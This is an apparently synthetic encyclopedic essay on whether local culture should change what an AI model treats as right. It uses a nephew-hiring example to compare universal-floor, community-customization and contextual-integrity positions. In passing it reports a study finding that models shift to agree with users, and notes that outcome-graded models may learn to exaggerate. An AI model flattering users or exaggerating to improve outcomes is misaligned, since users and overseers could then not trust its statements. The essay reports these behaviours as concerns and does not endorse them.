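# Local Context as a Moral Variable in AI Design

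## What local context is and how it reaches an AI system

In the design of AI systems, local context means the place, community, relationships and institutions in which people use a system's output. It became a research topic because developers train large language models, which generate text, on writing pooled from across the world, then offer the same model to people whose laws, manners and family obligations differ. A model trained this way is universal if it has the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, everywhere it is used. Few researchers deny that such a model needs some information about where its user is. The disagreement is over whether that information should only help the model apply one set of values correctly, or should also change what the model treats as right.

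Suppose a user types, "My brother wants me to get his son a job where I work. What should I do?" A sensible adviser would first ask which country this is in, whether the employer is a ministry or a family restaurant, whether the user has any say in hiring, what the son can do, and what the brother has done for the user over the years. These details are all context, but they affect the answer in different ways, which is easy to miss if they are all labelled "culture".

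### Facts, conventions and moral weight

Some of the details determine which facts are relevant, including which laws apply. If the user is an official in a US federal agency, the law nearly settles the question. The federal statute (reproduced by GovInfo, the government's publishing service) counts nephews as relatives and bars officials from appointing them to civilian posts in their own agency. It also bars officials from "advocat[ing] for" the appointment, which rules out putting in a good word with the hiring manager. The statute doesn't cover private firms, which mostly set their own policies.

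South Korea has different rules. Amendments to its Fair Recruitment Procedure Act took effect on 17 July 2019. According to a briefing on Legal 500, a guide to law firms, they prohibit improper solicitation, pressure and coercion in hiring, and stop employers from asking applicants for personal information unrelated to the job. Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment lawyers, adds that employers with fewer than 30 staff are exempt, and traces the change to scandals in which major institutions had favoured well-connected applicants. A user in Seoul may therefore need to know the size of the employer to tell which rules apply. An older anti-graft act also prohibits improper solicitation, so the exemption doesn't settle whether it is legal. An AI system that gets any of these rules wrong has made a factual mistake, whatever its values.

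Other details supply conventions. Say the user has decided to refuse. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, a paper written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, point out that people in some settings value bluntness as honesty, while people in others expect indirectness, face-saving and close attention to rank. In one family "I can't, it's against the rules" ends the conversation kindly. In another, the same sentence to an older brother is an insult, and the user would do better to offer help with the son's applications elsewhere, or to let an aunt carry the message. The decision is the same and only its delivery changes. (The line is not perfectly clean. A face-saving excuse that happens to be untrue raises a moral question as well as one of manners.)

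The remaining question is how much an uncle or aunt owes a nephew. Suppose two users face the same law, company policy and vacancy, and have equally qualified nephews. One user's community regards finding work for a nephew as a kindness that anyone may decline, while the other's regards it as a duty, much like looking after a parent. If the right advice differs between them, then local context is acting as a moral variable, meaning a feature of a situation that changes which action is right, or how much a reason counts, beyond changing the facts.

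The phrase "beyond changing the facts" is important here. In the second community, a user who refuses might lose a brother's friendship and the family's help in hard times. Someone who holds the same values everywhere would count these consequences too, so different advice for the two users does not yet show that the local norm has moral force of its own. It has that force only if the duty is itself a reason, one that would still count if the user could quietly let the application fail and the family would never find out.

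A related mistake is to infer how a system should judge from how people judge. *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that people judge an action by its context as well as its outcome. This is a plausible claim about human judgement, but it does not establish that people are right or that a model should follow them. Philosophers separate descriptive morality, the code a group holds, from normative morality, the code people ought to follow. Research on language technology often overlooks this distinction, as Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2025) note in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, a survey of 127 publications on culture in natural language processing.

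### Norms, values and data fields

A norm is a group's shared expectation about how to behave in a given situation. "People with good jobs find work for their nephews" can be a norm, and so can "staff do not recommend relatives". The same user can live under both, one at home and one at the office, so the user's country alone does not determine which norm applies.

"Value" is a looser word, and researchers use it in different ways. Liu and colleagues treat values as beliefs about desirable ends or behaviours, ranked by importance. These need not involve ethical judgement; beauty standards are one of their examples. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up a more demanding sense from the anthropologist David Graeber, in which values are conceptions of what is ultimately good, proper or desirable in human life. The paper contrasts this with the narrow economic conception that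 it finds behind most work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. On an economic reading, a user who gets the nephew the job has shown a preference for family over impartial hiring. But the same user may feel ashamed, believing that impartial hiring is the proper way to run an office, and that belief is a value in Graeber's sense. A developer who infers values from behaviour would miss it and record only the preference for family.

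A data field is a named slot in a dataset, form or prompt that holds one recorded value, such as country, language, marital status or number of employees. Facts tend to fit into fields well. The Korean threshold, for example, needs only a number and a comparison. Conventions fit less well, and whether moral weight fits at all is disputed. The nephew question depends on a relationship. Liu and colleagues list relationships and social settings as elements of culture in their own right, but found that most existing resources divide cultures by language or country and that the social side is understudied.

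### What "moral vector" means

A moral vector is an ordered list of numbers, one for each of several moral variables. In this case, the variables might be how strongly kinship obliges people, how much impartial hiring matters, and how much deference an older brother can expect. To use invented numbers, one town might score (0.8, 0.3, 0.6) and another (0.2, 0.9, 0.1). The term is usually a figure of speech, meaning that moral outlooks differ in several respects at once rather than along a single scale from strict to lax. Using it literally would require a formula that states what each number means and how to combine them.

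Some researchers do give formulas, though for rather different things. The closest to the everyday sense is a value system, as the term is used in technical work on artificial agents. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier attempts to represent what a stakeholder cares about by weighting or ordering a set of values. A list of those weights would literally be a moral vector.

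Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, use the very term "Moral Vector" for something inside a language model. As the model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers take the average hidden state for sentences that express a virtue and subtract the average for sentences that express the matching vice:

$V_f = E[H_{f,\text{virtue}}] - E[H_{f,\text{vice}}]$

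Here $f$ is one of five "moral foundations" from psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The result is a direction in the model's internal space, with no variable for the user's town.

Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, writes an agent's decision strategy as a vector, and gives an example that bears directly on universal models. A self-driving car has learned to drive in the Arizona desert, where collisions are unlikely. Its owner now takes it to the centre of Naples. An owner who accepts the car's driving style unchanged is implicitly putting a lower weight on human life than the designers intended. The arithmetic behind this is simple enough. A car that brakes whenever a sensor score passes a threshold can make two errors, braking for a plastic bag (a false positive) or failing to brake for a pedestrian (a false negative). If the threshold is the best one for some pair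 of costs, then

$\dfrac{L_{FP}}{L_{FN}} = \dfrac{d\,TPR}{d\,FPR} \times \dfrac{P_P}{P_N}$

where $L_{FP}$ and $L_{FN}$ are the costs of the two errors, the middle term is the rate at which the car gains correct stops for each extra needless one as the threshold moves, and $P_P/P_N$ is how common pedestrians are relative to harmless objects. Let pedestrians become ten times as common, in relative terms, and leave everything else alone. The unchanged threshold now implies that a missed pedestrian matters a tenth as much, compared with a needless stop, as it did in the desert.

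So a developer cannot show that a model applies the same values everywhere just by showing that its settings are the same everywhere. But the difference between Arizona and Naples in this example is factual: Naples and Arizona have different densities of pedestrians, and an engineer who wanted to keep the original values would adjust the threshold. The example is a strong argument for using local information, but it is not evidence for or against local morality.

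### How context gets into a language model

Most of what a model knows comes from pretraining, the first stage of its development, when it learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. What it learns about uncles, nephews and jobs depends on who wrote about them and in what spirit, whether in compliance manuals, novels or angry forum threads. In post-training, the next stage, developers show the model examples of good answers, have people rate alternative answers, and adjust the model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2025), whose acronym stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, compares post-training to a retriever, which governs how people reach the knowledge from pretraining and can tilt the model towards certain preferences. A model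 may therefore have learned a good deal about duties to relatives and still not mention them.

The ratings come from particular people. Mihalcea and colleagues cite a 2018 count of workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, which found that 75% were in the United States and 16% in India. The figure is old and covers only one platform, so it is a poor guide to who rates today's models, but it shows how raters can be concentrated in a few countries. If most raters think it improper to do favours for relatives, the answer to the nephew question will lean that way in every country. Raters who disagree may have little effect on the answer. According to *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026), a paper against aligning AI to aggregated human preferences, standard practice largely treats disagreement among raters as noise to average away.

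Once the developer releases the model with fixed weights, further context has to arrive as input. The company that runs an application can write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. An instruction such as "You advise staff of a public hospital in Busan" would narrow down the legal facts. The application can also search a collection of documents, such as statutes or the staff handbook, and add relevant passages to the model's input, which engineers call retrieval. The user's own words also provide context, perhaps more than the user intends. Korean has separate terms for an older and a younger brother, so a question in Korean may reveal who owes deference to whom when the English version does not.

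Leibo and colleagues observe that models often receive "only the bare text prompt", whereas a human adviser knows who is asking and why. They would like systems to have the region, the social roles of the people involved, current events, cultural practices, the time of day and local holidays. Without these, designers pick defaults bland enough for the least forgiving setting. Kazeev and Phan take a very different view of local values but agree that this context is often missing. In their example, a user asks whether a contract is enforceable without naming a jurisdiction, so the model has to assume one. It can guess from the user's internet address, the language of the query or the earlier conversation, but they think it best to ask. In the nephew case, asking "Do you work for a public body, and do you have a say in hiring?" would probably help more than a country setting.

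Both values and facts can reach a system through either its weights or its prompt. Pretraining supplies facts in bulk, and a system prompt can carry a moral instruction, such as to treat duties to kin as binding. Localization, the work of adapting a universal model to the language, law and customs of one place, can use any of these routes. The choice of route affects who has control. Developers alone decide how a universal model is trained, while the people who build on it or use it work through its inputs. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) envisages users personalizing what their own AI treats as appropriate, within limits, and communities and app developers having considerably more influence.

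### Three positions

Researchers take three broad positions on how local context should affect a model's behaviour. Kazeev and Phan take the first, that the same basic values should apply everywhere. They propose a floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no local norm may override. Context can supply facts and manners and can tip legitimate tradeoffs above the floor, but a model should not help with nepotistic hiring just because it is locally normal. The second position is that local norms can change what is right. Leibo and colleagues doubt that rational people would converge on a single ethics even under ideal conditions, and want communities to shape the norms of the systems they use, within broader societal constraints. Proponents of the third position doubt that anyone can give a model a culture as a setting. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*,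 argues that values emerge through social practice and that one cannot simply read them off behaviour and quantify them. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, hold that cultural alignment makes sense only within individual interactions. Both papers call for thick description, an account of an act that includes what it means to the people involved. The brother's request, for example, might be a casual enquiry, an attempt to call in an old debt, or a test of whether the user still counts as family. The first two positions overlap, since the first allows wide local variation and the second keeps outer limits. They differ on how much authority a local norm has when it conflicts with a general rule such as impartial hiring, and the third position raises the question of whether either side has understood the norm in dispute.

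## The case for the same values everywhere, with context as information

A doctor who switches drugs after learning that a patient is allergic to penicillin has new information but the same values. People who want a model to hold the same values everywhere think much of the local variation in its answers should work this way. Kazeev and Phan made a specific proposal based on this idea in June 2026. Its structure comes from constrained optimization, the branch of mathematics that looks for the best option within fixed limits. The model should maximize competence, which means tracking reality well enough to solve the user's actual problem. The limits are factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and the model may not breach them to gain competence. If every possible answer would breach a limit, the model declines, though Kazeev and Phan treat refusal as a fallback rather than the default.

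All four terms are narrower than they sound. Accuracy means doing well on forecasts and calibration tests, whatever the raters believe. Competence is judged by results, such as whether the business survives or the quarrel mends. Honesty means not seeking approval with statements that are false or misleading according to the model's own internal probabilities. Lawfulness mostly means not doing certain things, such as fabricating evidence, arranging bribes or helping someone evade a court. Its purpose is to protect the predictable, impersonal application of rules, and Kazeev and Phan say that this doesn't make every statute just.

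Honesty has to be a limit because lying can improve outcomes. Patients who hear an exaggerated account of a treatment's chances are more likely to stick to it, so a model graded purely on outcomes would learn to exaggerate. Kazeev and Phan are less strict about persuasion. They settle for a standard of integrity higher than the surrounding society's but short of absolute, because users would abandon a model that scolded anyone who wanted a sales pitch. Under this standard, the model writes the pitch but refuses to invent a customer testimonial. Kazeev and Phan insist that only the strictness of enforcement varies and that the direction stays fixed. But if strictness depends on what the surrounding institutions will tolerate, local norms have some influence on the minimum standard.

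### What may vary

Above the floor, much can vary by place. The easy cases are language, formality, holidays, rhetorical style and guesses about context the user left out. Kazeev and Phan also want local differences to change the substance of advice on what they call legitimate tradeoffs, such as individualism against collectivism or growth against conservation. A tradeoff counts as legitimate if no external benchmark shows one side to be right and a model can take either side without breaching the floor. They consider it incompetent to give career advice that assumes an individualist user to someone who isn't one.

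Suppose the user with the nephew works for a private firm with a referral scheme and wants help with a note to the hiring manager. A model built to this design could write the note, as long as the note mentioned the relationship and claimed nothing false about the nephew's experience. If the user instead works in a ministry that fills posts by open competition and wants the nephew's name moved up the list, the model would refuse, however normal such favours are locally. It would then help with other vacancies, the entrance exam and what to tell the brother.

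Kazeev and Phan list nepotistic hiring among the practices a model must not assist, but a family restaurant is a harder case, because an owner who hires a nephew as a cook may not be breaking any public rule. The natural reading is that the prohibition applies where an employer owes applicants an impartial process, and that the restaurant falls among the tradeoffs.

Kinship can change the advice without being a moral variable itself, because it matters through the user's goals. Kazeev and Phan let those goals decide which outcomes count, so a duty to kin carries weight for someone who wants to honour it, and presumably much less for a colleague from the same town who finds the custom a nuisance. On this reading, the town's norm has no authority of its own, and the town is a clue to what the user cares about.

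### How a norm can harm the people who hold it

Where officials sell favours and jobs go to relatives, a person who refuses to use connections mostly loses out. Kazeev and Phan accept this, and call such preferences rational adaptations rather than defects of character. The harm comes from everyone adapting at once. Kazeev and Phan cite the economists Hoff and Stiglitz, who use the term "equilibrium fictions" for shared beliefs that keep a bad arrangement stable. If everyone thinks the system is rigged, hardly anyone starts a firm that depends on trusting strangers. When someone tries anyway and fails, the neighbours take the failure as proof. Parents also pass these beliefs on, so values can outlast the institutions that produced them. Part of the evidence is a study by Nunn and Wantchekon that found lower trust today among descendants of the African populations most exposed to the slave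 trades. So the brother may be asking for something that he and the user would both be better off without, provided everyone else gave it up too.

Kazeev and Phan cite surveys on *wasta*, the Arabic term for using personal connections to get things done. About nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job this way was extremely widespread or quite common, and 68% of Europeans surveyed agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services. The paper presents these figures as evidence of values that majorities hold, but the questions were about how common or useful the practice is, and people can resent what they know to be common. Fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe on duty is never justifiable, which is better evidence because that question was about whether the practice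 is acceptable.

A cousin who helps one family work a corrupt system changes little, but an AI model can supply scripts, templates and justifications to everybody. Kazeev and Phan argue that a model aligned to local preferences would strengthen the beliefs that sustain such a system, and that a model committed to accuracy and uniform rules would weaken them, at least at the margin. They support the part of the argument about values with economic history, but for the part about AI they propose a mechanism without measuring its effect. They also cite Iraq and Afghanistan as evidence that outsiders can't transplant institutions without local legitimacy, and minimum standards chosen by developers abroad could meet the same problem.

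If this user declines to help while every other applicant's uncle helps, he ends up with an unemployed nephew and an angry brother. The argument shows that a community would gain if all its members stopped doing such favours, but not that one member would gain by stopping alone. A model that cared only about the user's outcome might well help with the favour. Kazeev and Phan therefore need lawfulness to be a limit, and under their position some users must accept a worse outcome for the sake of people they will never meet.

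### What 60 societies agree on

A developer could also defend universal values by showing that people everywhere already share them. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality consists of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, which predicts that people in every culture will approve of seven kinds of behaviour. They chose 60 societies from a large archive of ethnographies. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of material and had been studied by an ethnographer who stayed for more than a year and had a working knowledge of the language. The researchers gathered 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources. Two of them coded every paragraph for whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad, and a third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, went through the 1,426 that looked relevant.

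Once the coders had settled their disagreements, they had 962 observations, and 961 of them were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, among whom stealing openly could be admirable because it showed dominance. (Seven other paragraphs on the Chuuk approved of respecting property.)

| Behaviour | Societies with evidence of approval | Share of the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | 90% |
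| Helping kin | 47 | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 73% |
| Reciprocating | 43 | 72% |
| Deferring to superiors | 35 | 58% |
| Being brave | 32 | 53% |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | 9 | 15% |

A gap in the table doesn't mean disapproval. Ethnographers wrote about whatever interested them, and Curry and colleagues found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive. The coding rules also made approval fairly easy to find, since a bare mention of "family loyalty" counted as praise. Still, the coders were looking for counterexamples too, and a single odd paragraph about theft is a meagre haul from 60 societies. (Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) have since extended the search to 256 societies by machine reading, in *Moral universals*.)

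The result is awkward for the nephew question because the proposed universals include reasons both for and against the favour. The coding rules of Curry and colleagues list preferential treatment of family as an example of helping kin, but they also contrast fairness with favouritism. Fairness turned up in only nine societies, partly because the rules defined it narrowly. It was also the category on which the coders at first agreed least (0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), mostly because the third coder had counted sharing of every kind. Even allowing for the narrow definition, nothing here suggests that open competition for jobs is a human universal and favours for nephews a local quirk. Truth-telling, part of Kazeev and Phan's floor, isn't among the seven proposed universals either.

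The user wants to know which duty comes first, but the study could not measure that because Curry and colleagues recorded only whether a value was present, not how strongly people held it. Their impression was that all the societies might share the same values but rank them differently, with family ahead of the group in some places and behind it in others. The philosopher David Wong, in a comment printed with the study, doubted that any framework could justify uniquely correct answers to such conflicts. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi, a later Confucian, said that a son should follow righteousness over his father. If thinkers in one tradition can disagree about this, a model can't work out what to advise from a universal list of duties.

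Other critics doubted the theory itself. The psychologist Paul Bloom asked what could falsify it, given that some utilitarians deny that kinship has special moral weight, and pointed out that people also moralize about sex and the treatment of the dead. Curry and colleagues replied that those utilitarians are outliers and that much of sexual morality may also concern cooperation. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, also psychologists, objected that moral norms often make people worse off and that people favour whichever version suits them. In one experiment they cite, a player who had done three times the work thought a proportional split was fairer, while the other player preferred an equal one. This objection helps Kazeev and Phan. If a widespread norm can still do harm, agreement across cultures is a poor basis for a floor, and they were right to look for another.

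### The position as company policy

OpenAI has adopted part of this position. Its statement *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) describes a pilot in Estonia of a ChatGPT version for students that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. The company intends to keep one global model and adapt it, and it says that local relevance includes reflecting cultural norms and values. Under red lines that apply to every deployment, OpenAI promises to safeguard privacy and not to let its models enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, or be used to manipulate people or erode civic participation. In products offered directly to the public, localization may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". A student in Tallinn can get an explanation that follows the Estonian syllabus, but its facts should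 be the same as those given to a student in Texas.

The rule is part of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave. The *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority, from root rules that nobody can override down to guidelines that the context of a conversation alone can override. OpenAI says localization should never override anything above a guideline, "except as it relates to legal compliance". This limit applies to OpenAI's own consumer products. The company encourages businesses that build on its models to follow it but doesn't require them to, so an employer's in-house assistant might adapt more to local custom than ChatGPT does.

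OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced on 29 October 2026 that the document had been reorganized around five values. Models should stay true to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, help people to decide and act for themselves, and take care in what they do. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant social and professional norms, which is a new default. A new subsection covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the red-line principles unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same. The limit on localization was among those principles, so it appears to have survived. The document describes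 intended behaviour, and Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models do not yet fully match it.

OpenAI's rule is firmest about facts, where it matches Kazeev and Phan's position. But two people can agree on every fact about the nephew, the vacancy and the law and still disagree about what the user owes the brother. A rule about the balance of facts doesn't resolve that disagreement. Neither does the new default on social norms, since the user's family and office may hold opposite norms.

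### Whether the floor is itself local

Many critics argue that accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness are themselves a cultural package from the European Enlightenment, and that developers who call them a neutral minimum are promoting the norms of their own culture. Leibo and colleagues go further and reject the idea that moral views would converge at all. Kazeev and Phan concede that their defence comes from within a tradition, but reply that the origin of a requirement matters less than what it can be checked against. Accuracy can be checked against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against the model's own internal estimates, and lawfulness against how predictably people apply rules. They say views on gender roles or corruption have no such external check, so a developer could only count opinions.

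The reply succeeds for accuracy, because whether a US statute counts nephews as relatives doesn't depend on anyone's upbringing. But culture still affects which truths seem worth mentioning, and a model could give an accurate answer about hiring law to someone who was really worried about the brother.

The argument half succeeds for competence, because outcomes provide a test only after someone has chosen which outcomes matter. Kazeev and Phan admit that a recommendation about schooling might aim at earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion, and they let the user's goal decide. That is sensible for a product with a single user, but it is hardly neutral. Treating the nephew's future as one person's project sides against families who see it as a matter for the whole household.

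Honesty also has a real benchmark. A tester can reword a question to flatter or provoke and check whether the model's stated confidence follows its internal probabilities or the questioner's mood. This shows whether a model is honest, but not how much honesty should count against other things. Suppose the user wants to protect the brother's dignity by telling him, falsely, that the post is already filled. The benchmark identifies the sentence as false without settling whether sparing an elder brother's feelings could justify it. (If everyone in the family hears the phrase as a polite no, it may not even deceive.) The reply therefore gives a way to measure honesty but no argument for its priority.

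Lawfulness is the weakest part of Kazeev and Phan's floor, because officials can apply a cruel law with perfect regularity. Kazeev and Phan report that 67 countries criminalize consensual same-sex relations and that parents may lawfully hit their children at home in more than 130 jurisdictions, and they want a model to reject the attitudes behind both. Requiring predictable rules can't produce that result. Requiring accuracy would help with hitting children, since there is evidence that it harms them, but rejecting the criminalization of same-sex relations seems to need something like a principle of human rights, which OpenAI includes among its red lines and their floor leaves out. The nephew case is a dispute about impersonal treatment itself, and an index of how far a country's offices treat relatives like strangers can't settle the moral question of whether they should.

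The whole reply has the same problem. A researcher could also measure how reliably people obey their elders, by comparing what the elders said with what the young then did, but nobody would conclude that obedience belongs in the floor. An external check makes a requirement testable, but doesn't make it binding. Kazeev and Phan also argue that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules are preconditions for almost any set of goals, much as the philosopher John Rawls held that certain "primary goods" are useful whatever a person's plan of life. This is a better defence, but it makes the floor depend on claims about cause and effect, including the claim that nepotism harms the communities that practise it. The defence is convincing for a ministry that serves millions of strangers, but much less so for the restaurant.

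### When the law requires a falsehood

Lawfulness can also conflict directly with the rest of the floor. Kazeev and Phan separate laws that require a model to leave something out from laws that require it to say something false. The European "right to be forgotten" is of the first, milder kind. The resulting answers are strategically incomplete by their definition, but they still expect developers to comply, while reading the law as narrowly as possible and telling the user that a legal requirement affected the answer. If a gag order forbids that notice, the developer should publish a general description of the kinds of legal limits it applies in that country.

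A law that compels a false statement raises a different problem. Suppose a government requires AI services to affirm that its ministries hire purely on merit, and a user asks whether colleagues' relatives got in through connections. Kazeev and Phan would first have the model decline the subject wherever the law permits silence, so that it omits the truth rather than stating a falsehood. If the law requires the statement itself, no answer satisfies the whole floor, and the developer must obey or leave the market. Kazeev and Phan note that developers have done both.

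OpenAI's policy suggests one way to narrow the problem. The company promises to identify any information it adds to an answer, as well as anything it omits for legal reasons. A clear label could turn a false assertion into an accurate report. For example, "The law here requires this service to state that ministries hire on merit" is true even if ministries don't hire on merit. But a government that requires the statement may also forbid the label.

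## The case for letting local norms change what is right

Much work on AI alignment assumes, often without stating it, that moral disagreement is a kind of error. On this view, people would agree about what is right if they had enough time, information and reasoning ability, and were free from coercion. Leibo and colleagues call this the Axiom of Rational Convergence. Their main example is a 2004 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that a powerful AI should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together". Someone who accepts the axiom can treat two towns' different views about nephews as a temporary confusion, and hope that a clever enough system will work out which town is right.

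Leibo and colleagues call convergence an axiom because they think it is optional, like Euclid's parallel axiom. Euclid's axiom gives the geometry of a flat plane, but assuming instead that parallel lines converge, or that they diverge, gives a different geometry that is just as consistent. The researchers suspect that one can likewise build a coherent theory of AI safety without assuming convergence. The analogy is limited, because mathematicians have proved that the parallel axiom is independent of Euclid's others, and nobody has done anything similar for AI safety. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that a developer can decline to rely on the assumption, which seems right.

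They also doubt that the axiom is true, because deep disagreements persist among people with plenty of education, information and time. A believer in convergence could answer that no real debate has come close to ideal conditions, so these disagreements prove little. This reply may save the axiom, but it doesn't help a developer whose users disagree now.

More radically, Leibo and colleagues mostly reject the distinction between fact and opinion, because communities differ over what counts as good evidence. Their case doesn't need this claim, which is hard to reconcile with plain questions of law, such as whether a US official may hire a nephew. In practice they qualify the claim a little by separating disputes that better information might resolve from disputes between incompatible values. For disputes over values, they would ask "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with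 human values.

### What the four design principles would require

Leibo and colleagues propose four design principles: contextual grounding, community customization, continual adaptation and polycentric governance.

Contextual grounding means giving a system the background that a human adviser would have. For the nephew question, this would include details of the job and perhaps the family's religion, clan or ethnic group, since duties to kin often differ between such groups. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, the longer paper behind the framework, lists race, gender and other social identities among the things people use to judge what is appropriate. It also warns that a model given such data can easily learn to discriminate, for example by assuming that everyone with a certain surname wants to favour relatives.

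Community customization lets local norms change the advice itself. A provider would supply a base model with fundamental safety, ethical and legal safeguards. Communities and app developers would then make their own versions by writing rules into the prompt or retraining the weights. Suppose a hospital's version forbids recommending relatives, while an app run by the user's hometown association treats finding work for a nephew as an obligation. The user belongs to both and gets a different answer from each app. Leibo and colleagues needn't regard this as a malfunction, because people do follow different standards at work and at home, but the user still has to decide whether to recommend the nephew.

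*A theory of appropriateness* describes how people choose between a formal rule and a local norm. On a road with a posted limit of 65 miles an hour, drivers may all expect each other to go 75. A driver might obey the sign one day and keep up with the traffic the next, perhaps because somebody honked. Similarly, many offices have a handbook that forbids favours but still hire employees' relatives. The account is plausible as descriptive psychology, but it doesn't tell the user how to choose.

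Under continual adaptation, a system would keep learning from approval and disapproval after its release. If a scandal like those behind South Korea's 2019 hiring law turned local opinion against favours, the assistant could adjust without waiting for a new model. It would learn mostly from people who give feedback, though, and *A theory of appropriateness* concedes that members of a community will be tempted to leave that work to others. Adaptation can also turn into flattery. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) reports a test of two frontier models, both of which readily shifted to agree with users but did little to bring conflicts of values into the open. The study was small, with only three coders, and the researchers wrote the prompts themselves. Still, an assistant could plausibly support the user's refusal and then, later the same day, the brother's resentment.

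Polycentric governance would divide decisions among overlapping authorities. A legislature might prohibit improper solicitation, a platform might ban forged references, the employer might set a policy on referrals, and the user might decide how much family matters. The favour also affects rival applicants who belong to neither the family nor the town. Leibo and colleagues recognize such spillovers, and give the example of a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. They want courts, legislatures and negotiation to manage these effects, and each authority to have a defined role. But they don't say which authority prevails when the employer's app and the hometown's app disagree, whereas OpenAI's *Model Spec* contains a ranking.

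### Thick and thin morality

Leibo and colleagues think the obvious compromise, building the principles everyone shares into the base model and leaving the rest to communities, is harder than it sounds. They take their reasons from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who wrote in *Thick and Thin* (1994) that moral terms have "minimal and maximal meanings" (quoted in *Will We March with the World's Children*, Rector's essay on children's rights). Walzer's example was a march in Prague, where people carried signs demanding justice. Foreigners could understand the demand at once, because the marchers wanted justice in its thin sense, such as an end to arbitrary arrests. If the marchers had gone on to argue about how to share out hospital beds or university places, they would have drawn on a thick morality, with its own history and ideas of honour, duty and desert, and foreigners would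 have found the argument harder to follow.

Walzer thought that each society starts with a thick morality, and that thin principles are drawn from these moralities rather than serving as their foundation. Law & Liberty's *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin* explains that thin morality consists of features that recur within many thick moralities, such as objections to tyranny, brutality and the oppression of the poor. In the nephew case, both towns may well share a thin objection to officials who sell jobs. But how much an uncle or aunt owes a nephew, and what "fair" means when a cousin applies, are thick questions in each town.

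Leibo and colleagues also argue that a person inside one culture, using only its own vocabulary, can't tell which parts of morality are shared across cultures and which are local. They argue that children learn both parts together and, as adults, feel breaches of either just as strongly. As evidence, they point out that foragers rely on inherited techniques without necessarily knowing why these work, and that communities punish breaches of silly rules much as they punish breaches of important ones. An engineer who writes "be impartial between applicants" into a base model may therefore sincerely mistake a local norm for a human universal.

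This argument is persuasive about introspection, but people can also compare cultures, as Curry and colleagues did. Walzer's foreigners made a quick comparison too. A developer can therefore get some evidence about which principles are thin.

### Norms that belong to a sphere of life

Helen Nissenbaum, who writes on the ethics of information technology, ties norms to spheres of life, such as medicine, schooling or work, rather than to the towns and cultures discussed so far. In her theory of contextual integrity, each sphere has norms about who may pass personal information to whom, and a flow of information that breaks them is wrong unless somebody can justify it. A doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's depression but not the patient's employer. Suppose the brother mentions that his son had a breakdown last year. Telling the hiring manager would break the family's norms, and telling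 the brother who else applied would break the office's. An assistant that helps with the referral needs to know both sets of norms.

Mussgnug's *Technology as uncharted territory* (2025) extends the theory from information to practitioners' other established practices in a sphere, including their methods, procedures and standards of excellence. Some companies promise that their mental-health chatbots offer support comparable to therapy, but share users' disclosures for targeted marketing, which breaks the confidentiality that patients expect. Other developers estimate poverty from satellite images and phone data, often without the validation that specialists in measuring poverty expect, so aid may go to the wrong places. Mussgnug thinks AI ethics has encouraged such lapses by treating AI as new moral territory that needs its own principles (one review surveyed 200 sets of guidelines). The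 computer scientist Donald Gotterbarn mocked the same habit in 1991 by remarking that robbing someone with a scalpel would not be a problem of medical ethics.

Mussgnug asks that even general-purpose models respect the norms of each setting they are used in, as people have to when they move between the office, the church and a friend's house. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes a similar proposal to align AI systems with standards suited to their social roles. An assistant that gives advice on hiring would then have to follow the norms of hiring, regardless of its developer's views on families.

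Contextual integrity also includes a way to criticize norms. It favors established norms by default, because they may reflect lessons from past failures, but it allows a different practice to replace them if that practice better serves the purposes of its sphere. If a hospital exists to treat patients, a custom of hiring relatives fails when it puts worse nurses on the wards. In a family restaurant the same custom may be acceptable, since employing the family can be part of the business's purpose. This approach handles the restaurant more naturally than Kazeev and Phan's floor does. But the user is both a sibling and an employee, and the theory has no rule for deciding which sphere the brother's request belongs to. Mussgnug deliberately leaves "context" undefined and accepts that some cases involve several contexts, as seems to be true here.

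### Duties specific to a situation

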